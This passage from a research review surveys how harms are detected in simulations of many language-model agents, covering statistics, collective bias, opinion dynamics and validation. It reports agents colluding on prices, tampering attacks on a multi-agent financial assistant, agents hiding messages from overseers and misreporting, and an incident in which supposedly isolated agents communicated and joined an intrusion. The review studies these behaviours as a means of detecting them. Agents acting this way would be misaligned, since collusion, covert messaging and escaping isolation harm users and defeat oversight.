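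In Riedl's main experiment, with 600 groups of GPT-4.1 agents, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 0.05 on one measure of coordination, less than the 5% expected by chance. Yet when he combined all the p-values using Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln(*p*) over the groups, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. With no effect, each group contributes 2 on average, so the sum for 600 groups should be about 1,200, with a standard deviation of 49. If every group had a p-value of 0.2, the sum would be about 1,930, which is overwhelming evidence of an effect even though no group is significant alone.

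Fisher's method is appropriate for separate groups but not for ten agents in the same group, whose results depend on one another. The pooled result also doesn't identify which groups were coordinated, so it could not flag individual runs. The 3.5% is a little suspicious because even a weak effect should push that share above 5%, so the individual p-values may not have been well calibrated. Riedl also ran a different test on corrected scores and found an effect under all three sets of instructions, though the evidence was weaker under one of them (p = 0.02).

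### A paired run with one change

*HARP* (Rahman, Mahfuz and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of runs of a financial assistant. Seven specialist agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, checked requests such as bank transfers before a decision program approved or rejected them. Each request ran once normally and once with tampering, such as a lowered risk rating. Both runs started from the same database, so the difficulty of the request could not explain a difference between them.

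For each agent, the researchers scored how far its output in the second run departed from its output in the first, in numbers, wording, names and verdicts. *Local harm* is the total for the agents they tampered with, and *global harm* is the total for all agents. They define

harm amplification = global harm / local harm

When they tampered with one specialist and the system had no defences, local harm averaged 0.22 and global harm 0.87, and amplification was 3.91.

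The ratio can't be below 1, because global harm includes local harm. It would equal 1 only if every other agent produced exactly the same output twice, which language models rarely do. If there were four other agents and each one's output varied by 0.16 by chance, the ratio would be about 3.9 even if no harm had spread. A second clean run of each request would show how much of the difference is ordinary variation.

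A high ratio does not imply a bad outcome, either. Rahman and colleagues separately scored each run's *impact*, which reflects problems such as wrong decisions and corrupted data, from 0 to 1:

| Tampering, without defences | Amplification | Impact | Impact in clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 3.91 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| Several specialists together | 1.47 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Information that the agents share | 1.64 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
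| Delayed or recurring tampering | 1.49 | 0.49 | 0.04 |

A flag for amplification above 2 would catch only the least damaging of the four kinds of tampering, partly because tampering with more agents increases the denominator. The impact score is easier to interpret because the clean runs also have one to compare against.

### The same agents in a larger group

A baseline measured in a small population may not apply to a large one. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) found that groups of agents can develop a shared bias even if no individual agent has one. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) examined how such bias depends on the number of agents.

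The agents played a *naming game*. At each step, two random agents each choose one of two words, such as "husband" and "wife". Both gain 100 points if their words match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five encounters and don't know that they belong to a larger population. Neither word is better, so a population that settles on one much more often than the other has a collective bias.

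Calling a language model for every choice in a population of thousands would be too expensive. Flint and colleagues instead obtained each model's probability of choosing either word for all 1,365 possible memories, then simulated the agents with these stored probabilities. They did this for four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B) and 11 pairs of words.

With 24 agents, interaction amplified GPT-4o and Llama agents' preference for "Mexican" over "American". It also created a bias towards "African" over "White", a pair on which both models' agents started out neutral, and reversed a preference for "straight" over "gay", so that most populations settled on "gay". Testing agents individually would not have predicted which word a population would settle on. All four models had nearly the same initial tendency on "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi populations converged on "her" and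 the other two models' populations on "his".

Collective bias grew with population size. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that settled on "African" was:

| Agents | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above some population size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. This happened with as few as two agents for Llama on "short" and "tall", but only at about 10,000 for Qwen on "Black" and "White". Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only with six or more agents.

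#### Why size matters

In a small population, a few early choices can give either word a decisive lead, but in a large one such chance differences average out. Suppose agents initially choose each word with equal probability, and the population then moves to the favoured word if at least 45% chose it at the start. With this same slight advantage, the favoured word wins in 62% of runs with 10 agents, 86% with 100, and more than 99.9% with 1,000.

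Flint and colleagues describe the limit of an infinite population with the equation

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*)

Here *x*ₖ is the share of agents with memory *k*, and *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The first term counts agents that leave memory *k*, and the sum counts those that arrive at it. Agreement on one word is *stable* if the population returns to it after a small disturbance.

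For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement on the favoured word was stable. Agreement on the other word was sometimes stable too, but populations reached it from fewer starting points. Llama's choice between "less" and "more" was an exception. Neither agreement was stable, so large populations remained mixed.

#### What a small test can miss

A researcher who tested five Llama agents on "straight" and "gay" would not see the reversal that appears with six. A clean reading at one population size therefore does not rule out a problem at another.

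Detecting the same tendency also takes more runs in a small population. With three GPT-4o agents, "African" wins about 60% of the time, and it takes about 200 runs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. With 100 agents, ten runs would usually be enough. A pilot with a few agents and a few runs can easily miss a bias that is almost certain in the full population.

Testing several group sizes and following the trend would help. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) tested three models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that the same type of curve described the majority's pull at every size. As groups grew, this pull tended to stay the same or increase, while the agents' own bias tended to weaken, so larger groups were likely to be at least as susceptible to collective misalignment as the groups of 50 in the main study. Extrapolation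 may work when the pattern is this regular, but extrapolating from tests with fewer than six agents would not have revealed Llama's reversal.

Flint and colleagues studied populations in which all agents ran the same model and any two could meet. They also tried a version in which agents gave short reasons for their choices. Bias still grew with population size, but they have not yet tested whether reversals occur there. The exact thresholds probably do not carry over to other tasks, and they make no claim about which word a population should choose.

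### Many statistics, many looks

A researcher who doesn't know what harm to expect may compute many statistics, and each one is another chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent statistics each have a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in a harmless run is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

For example, the 2025 preprint of the naming-game study checked the stored probabilities by comparing them with Phi-4's written answers for 64 possible memories. Four comparisons differed at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about three such differences, and would produce four or more about 40% of the time, so these four don't necessarily indicate faults in the method.

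The simplest remedy, the *Bonferroni correction*, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. With 20 statistics, a statistic would raise a flag only if its p-value were below 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it misses more harms. Suppose a statistic catches 90% of runs with a certain harm at the 5% level. If its values follow a bell curve with the same spread in harmful and harmless runs, it would catch only about 55% of them at the stricter level.

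The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is less strict because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flags instead of the chance of any false alarm. The researcher sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, compares the *k*-th with 0.05 × *k*/20, and flags every statistic up to the last one whose p-value is below its limit. If the lowest five p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.009 and 0.03, the limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075, 0.01 and 0.0125, so the first four statistics are flagged. Bonferroni would flag only the first. Some of the flags may be false, which is acceptable if someone will examine each one anyway.

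Checking one statistic repeatedly during a run causes a similar problem. If a researcher tests a running average at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. That is lower than the 40% for ten independent tests because each check reuses the earlier data.

Simulations allow a more direct correction for both problems. The researcher can run a harmless version many times, record the most extreme reading from each run across all statistics and rounds, and set the threshold so that only 5% of these runs cross it. This accounts for overlap between statistics such as the Gini coefficient and the top share, which Bonferroni ignores. But the threshold is still higher than for a single test at the end, so a brief or mild harm is easier to miss. If some of the supposedly harmless runs contain the harm, the threshold will be higher still.

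### How many flags are right?

A detector with a 5% false-alarm rate can still be wrong about most of the runs it flags if harmful runs are rare. Suppose 1% of runs are harmful and the detector catches 90% of them. In 10,000 runs, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 495 (5%) of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 585 flags, about 15%, are right.

Raising the threshold makes the flags more reliable but misses more harms. With the same bell curves as before, the results would be:

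| False-alarm rate | Harmful runs caught, of 100 | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 1% | 73 | 99 | 42% |
| 0.1% | 44 | 10 | 81% |

The best row depends on what happens after a flag. If someone only reads the log, the first row may be a good choice, since reading 585 logs instead of 10,000 finds 90% of the harmful runs. But if each flag delays a product for a month, people will probably start to ignore a detector when 85% of its flags are wrong.

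Tests often contain a far higher share of harmful cases than normal use, which makes detectors look more reliable than they will be. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, half the requests could trigger an attack. One of the defences, IntegrityGuard, used a language model to check each specialist's work. When the researchers corrupted shared information, IntegrityGuard reduced the attack success rate from 71% to under 5%, but it also wrongly flagged about a third of harmless requests. Even if it flagged every attack that failed, about three quarters of its alarms in the test would have been correct. If only 1% of requests were attacks and its error rates stayed the same, fewer than 3% of its alarms would be correct.

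A careful second check can remove many false alarms, but it should examine the flagged run itself, because rerunning the simulation from the beginning might give a different outcome. In Huang and colleagues' study, sellers given plain instructions colluded in only one of five runs, so a rerun without collusion would not have shown that the first flag was wrong.

### What a clean result rules out

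The same sellers did not collude in any of five runs when their instructions advised them to value long-term returns. If the true collusion rate is *p*, the chance of five clean runs is (1 − *p*)⁵. This stays above 5% until *p* reaches about 0.45, so at 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 45%.

| Clean runs | Highest harm rate still compatible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
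| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 30 runs, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of runs. The calculation requires independent runs, so five runs of 100 agents each still count as five.

It also assumes that the detector never misses a harmful run. If it catches only 90%, five clean readings allow a harm rate of up to 50%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 332 runs instead of 299. If it cannot detect a certain harm at all, clean readings put no limit on how often that harm occurs.

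## Social effect or model artefact

A statistically sound flag can still mislead, because the pattern behind it may come from the language model's tendencies rather than from interactions between the agents. Whether that matters depends on what the researcher wants to predict.

Suppose 20 agents debate whether a town should spend its transport budget on rail or roads, and every run ends with support for roads. If a company plans to deploy 20 copies of the same model to advise the town, this result is a useful warning even if it comes entirely from a tendency of the model, because the deployed copies will share it. If the agents stand in for the town's residents, the same result may be an *artefact*, a pattern that comes from the model or the set-up and would not appear among people.

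A simulation can also model people better than it models AI assistants. Agents with personas based on survey respondents might reproduce the range of opinion in the town, but deployed assistants would have no such personas and might disagree with each other much less.

### How far one opinion moves another

Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured how strongly single agents respond to a neighbour. The agents gave opinions from 0 to 100. Yang showed an agent one neighbour's stated opinion and recorded the agent's revised opinion, then repeated this with a different opinion from the neighbour and everything else unchanged. The *coupling gain* is the slope of the line through the results:

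γ = change in the agent's revised opinion / change in the neighbour's stated opinion

An agent with a γ of 0 ignores its neighbour, and one with a γ of 1 adopts any change in full.

| Model | Coupling gain | Shift if the neighbour says 80 instead of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.43 | 26 points |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | 17 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 15 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 11 points |
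| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 9 points |

The uncertainty is only about 0.01 in either direction, and rewording the prompt did not change the values.

As a control, Yang replaced the neighbour's opinion with a number that had no stated source. DeepSeek's coupling was 0.47 with a neighbour and 0.50 with the number, and Claude's was 0.11 and 0.09. The agents apparently treated the neighbour's opinion as evidence without regard to its source. Convergence after an exchange of opinions is therefore weak evidence of conformity or trust, since the same numbers without a source might have had a similar effect. For deployed agents, the shift is real whatever its cause, but hiding who said what would probably not reduce it.

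### Starting the group somewhere else

Yang's validity test runs the same discussion from several different starting points. If the agents average their opinions, a group that starts higher ends higher by the same amount. If the model imposes its own view, every group ends in the same place. In general,

final mean = (1 − κ) × starting mean + κ × *p*

where *p* is the answer the model gives when asked alone and κ is the strength of its pull, from 0 to 1. The slope of the final mean against the starting mean is 1 − κ. The *bias* is the final mean minus the starting mean. For example, if *p* is 2, κ is 0.5 and the group starts at 48, it ends at 25, a bias of −23.

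Yang tested six claims with four of the models. On remote work, social media, nuclear power and genetically modified food, the groups ended within 1.5 points of their starting mean on average. The results were very different for two claims that the evidence has settled:

| Claim | DeepSeek | Claude | GPT-5.5 | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are harmful | −6.5 | −28.3 | −26.6 | −0.4 |
| The Earth is flat | −18.4 | −46.2 | −46.1 | −0.2 |

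Groups of Claude agents ended near 2 on the flat-Earth claim wherever they started, and Claude also answered 2 when asked alone. A researcher who used these groups to study how misinformation dies out would mostly be measuring what Claude already knew. Yang makes this criticism of a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues, which attributed consensus among agents to a general bias towards accuracy. In Yang's data, that explanation fits only some models, and only on settled claims.

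Answers near 0 are at the end of the scale, which could distort the averages. Yang therefore repeated the test with facts whose answers are further from the ends, such as the share of the Earth's surface that is water (71%). Qwen's groups reached the same answer whether they started at 15 or at 90. GPT-5.5 and Claude did so for two of three facts, while Gemini's groups mostly stayed near their starting mean. Where groups moved to the same answer from both below and above, the end of the scale cannot explain the shift.

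Yang counts a bias as an artefact if its 95% interval excludes zero, so Claude's shift of 0.7 points on nuclear power would count even though it is too small to matter. Agents that average their opinions and agents that never change their minds would both give a slope of 1 and a bias of 0, so a researcher should check that opinions moved closer together before concluding that the agents averaged them.

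### One neighbour and a group

The coupling gain did not predict what happened in groups. In written debates among six agents, DeepSeek groups stayed split despite having the highest coupling gain. Groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 agents, which had the lowest, came close to consensus.

Yang then measured how far an agent moved towards a whole group whose written opinions differed from its own. This *group coupling* was 0.22 for Claude, 0.21 for GPT-5.5 and at most 0.01 for the other three. Across 16 models, including 11 with publicly available weights, higher group coupling correlated with a smaller final spread of opinions (−0.70).

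When a single neighbour wrote an argument instead of a number, DeepSeek agents still moved towards it, with a coupling of 0.27, but they hardly moved towards a group. Averaging models of opinion cannot easily explain this difference. They add up each neighbour's influence, so an agent that responds to one neighbour must also respond to five who agree. Yang calls the evidence against additive models only suggestive, because the negative association between coupling to one neighbour and coupling to a group had a p-value of 0.07. Still, researchers studying how agents behave in groups should measure their coupling in groups.

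None of the five models moved away from a hostile neighbour. When Yang set up two opposed communities, the gap between them shrank to about half its original size or less. It persisted only when the agents had a built-in confirmation bias. Lasting polarization among such agents may therefore come from their instructions. However, El and colleagues found repulsion in GPT-4o-mini on political statements, so this does not hold for every model.

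### Agreement drift

A model may also favour one side of a debate. *Network Effects and Agreement Drift in LLM Debates* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026) simulated 100 agents debating the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Opinions ran from 0 (strong disagreement that it is the same ship) to 6 (strong agreement). In each round, every agent debated a randomly chosen neighbour. If the agent accepted the neighbour's argument, the software moved the agent's opinion one point closer to the neighbour's. If the agent rejected the argument, the software moved its opinion one point further away.

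With Llama 3.1 and two equal camps, the population moved to agreement within about 20 to 40 rounds, unless the network kept the camps completely apart. The researchers then made one camp a minority and afterwards swapped the sides:

| Starting opinions | Usual result when the camps were in contact |
|---|---|
| 70 agree, 30 disagree | The minority disappears within 20 to 30 rounds |
| 30 agree, 70 disagree | Disagreement dominates, but without full consensus |
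| 90 agree, 10 disagree | The minority disappears even faster |
| 10 agree, 90 disagree | Strong disagreement dominates, with a few agreeing agents left |

A monitor for silenced minorities would flag the first row, but pressure from the majority explains only part of the result. When the sides were swapped so that the minority agreed with the statement, a minority of the same size lasted longer.

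Cau and colleagues use the term *agreement drift* for an asymmetry in how agents change their opinions. When agents with opposing opinions about a statement meet, they move towards agreeing with it more often than towards disagreeing with it. This differs from sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, because the drift favours one position no matter who holds it. Models of human opinion usually assume that persuasion works equally well in both directions, so a simulation with agreement drift may exaggerate how easily people would reach consensus.

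The agents debated only one statement, that the ship was the same. They may be inclined to agree with whatever they debate, or the model may be biased towards this answer to a famous puzzle. Reversing the statement, as Erisken and colleagues did with their moral questions, would distinguish between the two explanations. Cau and colleagues cite earlier studies, though, that found a similar effect in other settings.

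It is also unclear how many models show the drift. The April 2026 version ran each configuration once and reports an even stronger drift for Gemma 3, but its Gemma agents knew the distribution of their neighbours' opinions. A later version with repeated runs describes Gemma as largely static when the agents lack that information. The original claim that the drift holds across models therefore needs more evidence.

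### What happens when agents put beliefs into words

Text conveys opinions imprecisely, and small errors can add up. In *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026) measured these errors by storing each agent's belief as a probability outside the language model. In their simulation, 20 agents discussed whether a fictional town should expand its railway or keep its roads.

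When an agent spoke, a language model turned the agent's belief into a comment of one or two sentences. The model then read the comment in a separate step and estimated how strongly it supported the railway. Listeners used a fixed formula to update their beliefs from this estimate. Any difference between the speaker's belief and the estimate therefore came from writing or reading the comment.

Each of the four models distorted opinions differently. The last column gives the final consensus among easily persuaded agents whose beliefs averaged 0.50 at the start.

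| Model | Typical distortion | Final consensus |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Exaggerates both sides | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Exaggerates both sides | 0.44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exaggerates opposition to the railway | 0.15 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Shifts every opinion against the railway | 0.01 |

With Claude, for instance, a belief of 0.35 reached listeners as 0.24. Exaggeration on both sides largely cancels out in a balanced group, but errors in one direction accumulate. Suppose every comment sounds 0.03 less favourable than its author's belief. Agents that simply adopt what they hear would fall from 0.50 to 0.20 in ten rounds. If their starting opinion instead keeps a weight of 0.3, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, they settle at the value for which

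*x* = 0.7 × (*x* − 0.03) + 0.3 × 0.50

which is 0.43. The experiment showed the same contrast. In populations that included stubborn agents, the Friedkin–Johnsen prediction explained 93% to 99% of the variation in final beliefs, depending on the model.

A check based only on correlation could easily have missed the problem. The correlation between speakers' beliefs and listeners' readings was at least 0.94 for every model, but it would be the same if every reading were too low by the same amount. Comparing the average belief with the average reading would reveal the shift.

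Akbar and colleagues could not tell how much of the distortion came from writing and how much from reading. Having one model read another's comments would help separate the two. The study also used the fixed formula instead of the language model to update opinions, so the size of the drift may differ in ordinary agents. The researchers compared the results with theory rather than with human discussions. In a study of residents, the distortion is an error to remove, but deployed agents that pass opinions to one another as text might distort them in the same way, and the drift would then be a real hazard.

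### How closely agents resemble people

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested whether 45 language models could predict how groups of people answer questions. The benchmark combines 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and choices between gambles. In simplified form, a model's score is

score = 100 × (1 − distance from people's answers / distance of an even guess from people's answers)

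The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of percentages. If 80% of people choose option A and 20% choose B, an even guess of 50–50 is 30 points away. A model that predicts 62–38 is 18 points away, which is 40% closer than the even guess, so it scores 40.

The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 on average, and ten models did worse than an even guess. Letting Claude reason before answering lowered its score slightly, to 39.5. Some of the weaknesses matter for detecting harm:

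- **Disagreement.** The training that turns a raw language model into an assistant improved predictions where most people agreed, but made them worse where people were most divided. A simulation might therefore understate how divided a population is.
- **Choices.** Models predicted stated attitudes better than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. An agent might express a realistic opinion and then act unrealistically.
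- **Unpleasant traits.** Even the best models were often worse than an even guess on questions about manipulativeness and conspiracy beliefs. A simulated society might contain too few manipulators, which would make a clean result falsely reassuring.
- **Specific groups.** Scores fell by 9.9 points when models had to answer for people with a given level of religious practice, but only by 1.2 points for men or women. A parity gap between simulated religious groups could reflect a poor portrayal of one of them. Hu and colleagues chose questions on which groups differ most, so the fall is probably smaller on others.

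Models with more general knowledge scored higher on SimBench, so newer models may do better, but that needs testing. The benchmark also consists of isolated questions, so a model that answers them realistically may still not interact realistically.

Evidence about interaction is weaker. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, reviewed simulations that use language models to represent people and found that researchers often validate them by whether the behaviour looks plausible. The review's preprint, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), covered 35 studies. In many of them, the researchers themselves, paid crowd-workers or another language model judged how human the agents seemed. Agents that debate politely and reach agreement could pass such a test even if real people would never have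 agreed.

Larooij and Törnberg recommend a stricter standard, *operational validity*, meaning that a simulation's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose. One study in their review compared agents directly with people. Like Reddit users, the agents tended to follow an early like or dislike, but they did so more strongly than people did. Hashemi and colleagues' comparison with Music Lab gave a similar result for models that do not reason before answering.

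Another risk is that agents may reproduce a known social pattern because their training data, which includes scientific papers, describes it. An effect that appears emergent may then be a remembered one, which would make the simulation circular as a study of people. But a deployed agent would have learned from the same papers, so the effect could still occur in practice.

### Simulations as tests of mechanisms

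In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) reply to critics that theoretical arguments about what language models lack can resolve only part of the debate, and that only rigorous testing can show how useful the simulations are.

Supporters of agent-based models have an older defence, which does not require the agents to closely resemble people. A simulation with a few simple rules can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a complex outcome, though not that it causes that outcome in any real society. That can be enough to justify looking for a harm in safety research. For example, if a population develops a bias that its individual members lack, testers know that checking agents individually may not be enough.

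Larooij and Törnberg object that language models weaken this defence. With simple rules, a researcher can see which assumption produced the outcome, but nobody can fully explain why a language model gave a particular answer. Simulations built on language models may therefore lack both the clarity of formal models and the accuracy of data-based ones. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) adds that a narrow focus on the simulation itself limits what the work can contribute to social science.

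The defence works best when the researcher changes one thing and the outcome changes with it. Yang's communities stayed apart when the agents had confirmation bias and drew together when they did not, so the bias was enough to keep these agents divided. The experiment does not show how much of the division in a real town has the same cause.

### Does the flag survive?

A researcher can test a flag by rerunning the simulation with one part of the set-up changed:

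| Change | What to do | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Use models from several companies | A pattern that only one model produces |
| Wording | Paraphrase the instructions, reverse the statement and swap the sides | A pull towards "agree" or towards a particular phrase |
| Order of speakers | Shuffle it in every run | An advantage for whoever speaks first |
| Network | Give agents more or fewer neighbours | A pattern that needs a particular set of links |
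| Starting opinions | Begin high, low and evenly split | The same ending from every start |

Population size belongs on the list too, since some biases appear only in larger groups.

Yang applied several of these checks to the written debates. The figures are the average spread of final opinions, in points on the 100-point scale:

| Set-up | Claude and GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen |
|---|---|---|
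| Six agents, all linked | 3 and 5 | 59 to 76 |
| Six agents in a ring, two neighbours each | 35 and 36 | 64 to 72 |
| Six agents in a ring, four neighbours each | 9 and 8 | 57 to 75 |
| Six agents, all linked, uneven starting opinions | 2 and 7 | 41 to 68 |
| Ten agents | 4 and 11 | 66 to 76 |

If a spread below 20 were flagged as suspicious consensus, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups would be flagged in every set-up except the sparse ring, and groups of the other models would never be flagged. Even in the sparse ring, Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended closer together than the others, so it is worth comparing the size of the effect as well as whether it crosses the threshold. Yang's groups had at most ten agents in these debates, so larger populations still need testing.

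The changes a flag should survive depend on the target. For a planned deployment, the researcher should keep the intended model and instructions, and vary what will vary in use. A flag that disappears with another company's model may still be a correct warning about the intended one. Similarly, if the first speaker always gains an advantage and the deployed system has a fixed speaking order, the advantage is real, and rotating the order might remove it.

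A claim about people should hold when the simulation is run with a different model, because people do not share the quirks of any one model. But agreement between models is not independent confirmation, since companies train them on similar text with similar methods. All five of Yang's main models either moved towards a hostile neighbour or did not move, so simulations with any of them could miss conflicts in which people drive one another further apart.

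The checks also need repeating when new models come out. Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are now old. Yang used newer models, as did Akbar and colleagues, but none of these studies covers the systems that companies released in late 2026. Measuring a new model's response to one neighbour takes little compute because it requires only one agent at a time. However, Yang's results suggest that the model's response to a group would better predict how a population will behave.

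## Harms that nobody thought to measure

A flag that passes all these checks still concerns a harm that someone had in mind when choosing the statistic. A researcher who computes a Gini coefficient is guessing that harm will appear as unequal earnings, and one who computes a parity gap is guessing that it will follow known labels. An *unanticipated harm* is one that a simulation's designers did not have in mind when they chose what to measure.

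Unexpected harms also occur in real systems. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the outside evaluator METR, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a July 2026 evaluation communicated anyway, and about 700 of them joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who assumed the agents were isolated would have had no reason to measure how they influenced one another.

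### Six harms and four statistics

The table compares six kinds of harm with four of the statistics from earlier sections. Entries marked "E" rest on an experiment, and those marked "R" rest on reasoning. The last column names a measure that responded to the harm, or to something close to it, in an experiment.

| Harm | Parity gap | Gini of earnings | Influence asymmetry | Opinion variance | A measure that responds |
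|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One labelled group loses out | Reacts (E) | Reacts (R) | Reacts (R) | No change (R) | Outcomes by label |
| One agent captures the resources or the debate | No change (R) | Reacts (E) | Reacts (E) | Looks better (R) | Leader's share |
| A shared resource collapses | No change (R) | Can look better (E) | No change (R) | No change (R) | Size of the pool |
| Agents agree under pressure | No change (R) | No change (R) | Reacts (E) | Looks better (E) | Change since the first round |
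| Agents collude against outsiders | No change (R) | Can look better (R) | No change (R) | No change (R) | Price the buyer pays |
| Agents coordinate in secret | No change (R) | No change (R) | No change (R) | No change (R) | Information measures |

Only six of the 24 entries in the middle columns are based on experiments. Wu and colleagues' secret instructions widened the parity gap, and kings who lied in SovSim raised the Gini coefficient. In Pitre and colleagues' debates, influence asymmetry rose both when one agent dominated and when agents had to agree without evidence. GPT-5's Gini coefficient was slightly lower in the games where the pool collapsed. Okawa's groups approached unanimity as their bias grew, which lowers the variance.

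The entries based on reasoning describe typical cases, and exceptions are easy to construct. Collusion can make the Gini coefficient look better because sellers who all post the same high price earn the same amount, whereas when sellers undercut one another, often only one wins each round. But if the colluding sellers took turns winning, the Gini coefficient might not change much.

A researcher who computed all four statistics would probably miss collusion against outsiders and secret coordination. The measures in the last column would help, but someone has to think of each one first.

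### A catalogue of expected failures

One way to reduce the number of surprises is to start from a long list of possible failures. Huang and colleagues, whose pricing, queueing and medical experiments appeared in earlier sections, compiled a list of 15:

| Risk | What counts as the failure |
|---|---|
| Tacit collusion | Sellers keep prices high |
| Priority monopolization | Some agents use up the cheap resource and another cannot finish |
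| Competitive task avoidance | Nobody takes on a necessary but unattractive task |
| Strategic misreporting | An agent passes on false or incomplete information |
| Exploiting private information | A better-informed seller takes most of the gain |
| Majority sway | The final decision follows a popular but wrong opinion |
| Deference to authority | The final decision follows a mistaken expert |
| No agreement without an arbitrator | Agents with conflicting norms never settle on a plan |
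| Over-adherence to instructions | Agents follow an outdated order despite new evidence |
| Clarification failure | Agents act on an ambiguous request without asking |
| Role allocation failure | Agents duplicate one another's work |
| Unstable roles | Agents abandon their roles to earn more |
| Resource overreach | Agents' combined demands congest a shared resource |
| Steganography | Agents hide messages from overseers |
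| Semantic drift | A message changes meaning as agents pass it on |

Many of these failures have familiar human counterparts, such as cartels and deference to senior doctors, and none of them surprised the researchers. Huang and colleagues built a scenario in which each failure could occur and defined an indicator for it in advance. Their experiments therefore show that agents can fail in expected ways, but they don't test whether a researcher would notice an unexpected failure.

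In the task-avoidance experiment, three agents had five rounds to divide three necessary steps among themselves. They failed in 9 of 18 runs, including all three runs in which two of the steps offered very little reward for the time they took. In the arbitration experiment, agents representing three cultures planned a festival. They reached the required agreement score in one of three runs without a mediator and in all three runs with one. However, the mediator also awarded the score, so it was judging its own work.

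Not every risk in the catalogue is clearly emergent. GPT-4o always asked for clarification when it received ambiguous travel or trading requests directly, but never when it was the first agent in a pipeline, with the job of turning requests into plans or orders. The first agent acts before it hears from any other, so testing it alone with the same instructions would probably show the same failure to ask.

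Researchers can also use an indicator to detect a failure but explain it wrongly. In one experiment, ten agents discussed a false news story for five rounds. Seven searched popular outlets, three checked specialist sources, and a separate summary agent gave the verdict. The summary agent called the story true in six of ten runs. Huang and colleagues suggest that it may have conformed to a false majority, but in four of those six runs more agents judged the story fake than true. Weakening the majority's influence might have made these verdicts worse.

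### Favouritism that action counts missed

*Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026) describes a harm that one common kind of check would miss. Each simulation had 20 agents, split evenly between two meaningless labels, Kappa and Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met a random partner and chose among a compliment, cooperation, an alliance offer, a neutral reply, gossip and criticism. Friendly actions increased the two agents' trust in each other, which started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

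Lee tested six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, small by current standards, and ran each version of the simulation 20 times per model. Agents trusted both groups about equally when they could not see their partners' labels. When they could, agents on all six models trusted their own group more, with gaps ranging from 0.014 for OLMo 2 to 0.100 for Qwen3.

An auditor who counted each type of action would have found no increase in criticism or gossip. For Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, the mix of actions hardly changed. The difference was in who received each action. Compared with how they treated other partners, Qwen3 agents complimented those from their own group 15 percentage points more often, cooperated with them 16 points more often, and gave them neutral replies 30 points less often.

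Earlier experiments with arbitrary labels could not show how such a preference builds up because, as *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) notes, they asked for a single decision about peers the agent never interacted with. Lee's finding that trust followed labels among language-model agents also provides some of the evidence that Caticha and colleagues' theory lacked. But Lee did not measure opinions, so it is unclear which of the theory's four states these populations were in.

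#### Why a parity gap would miss it too

Suppose Kappa and Tilon agents both compliment 60% of partners from their own group and 45% of partners from the other group. Both groups then receive compliments in about 52% of encounters, so the parity gap between them is zero.

Lee recommends checking whether different groups end up with different trust scores or resources. That comparison would miss mutual favouritism between groups of equal size, because both groups could end up with similar scores and resources. Grouping the actions by both the giver's label and the receiver's label would reveal it.

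The parity gap does appear if one group is smaller. With 15 Kappas and 5 Tilons, Kappas would receive compliments in 56% of encounters and Tilons in only 48%, although both groups behave the same way. A pilot with equal groups could therefore miss a disadvantage that minorities would face in a real deployment.

#### Adding up or snowballing?

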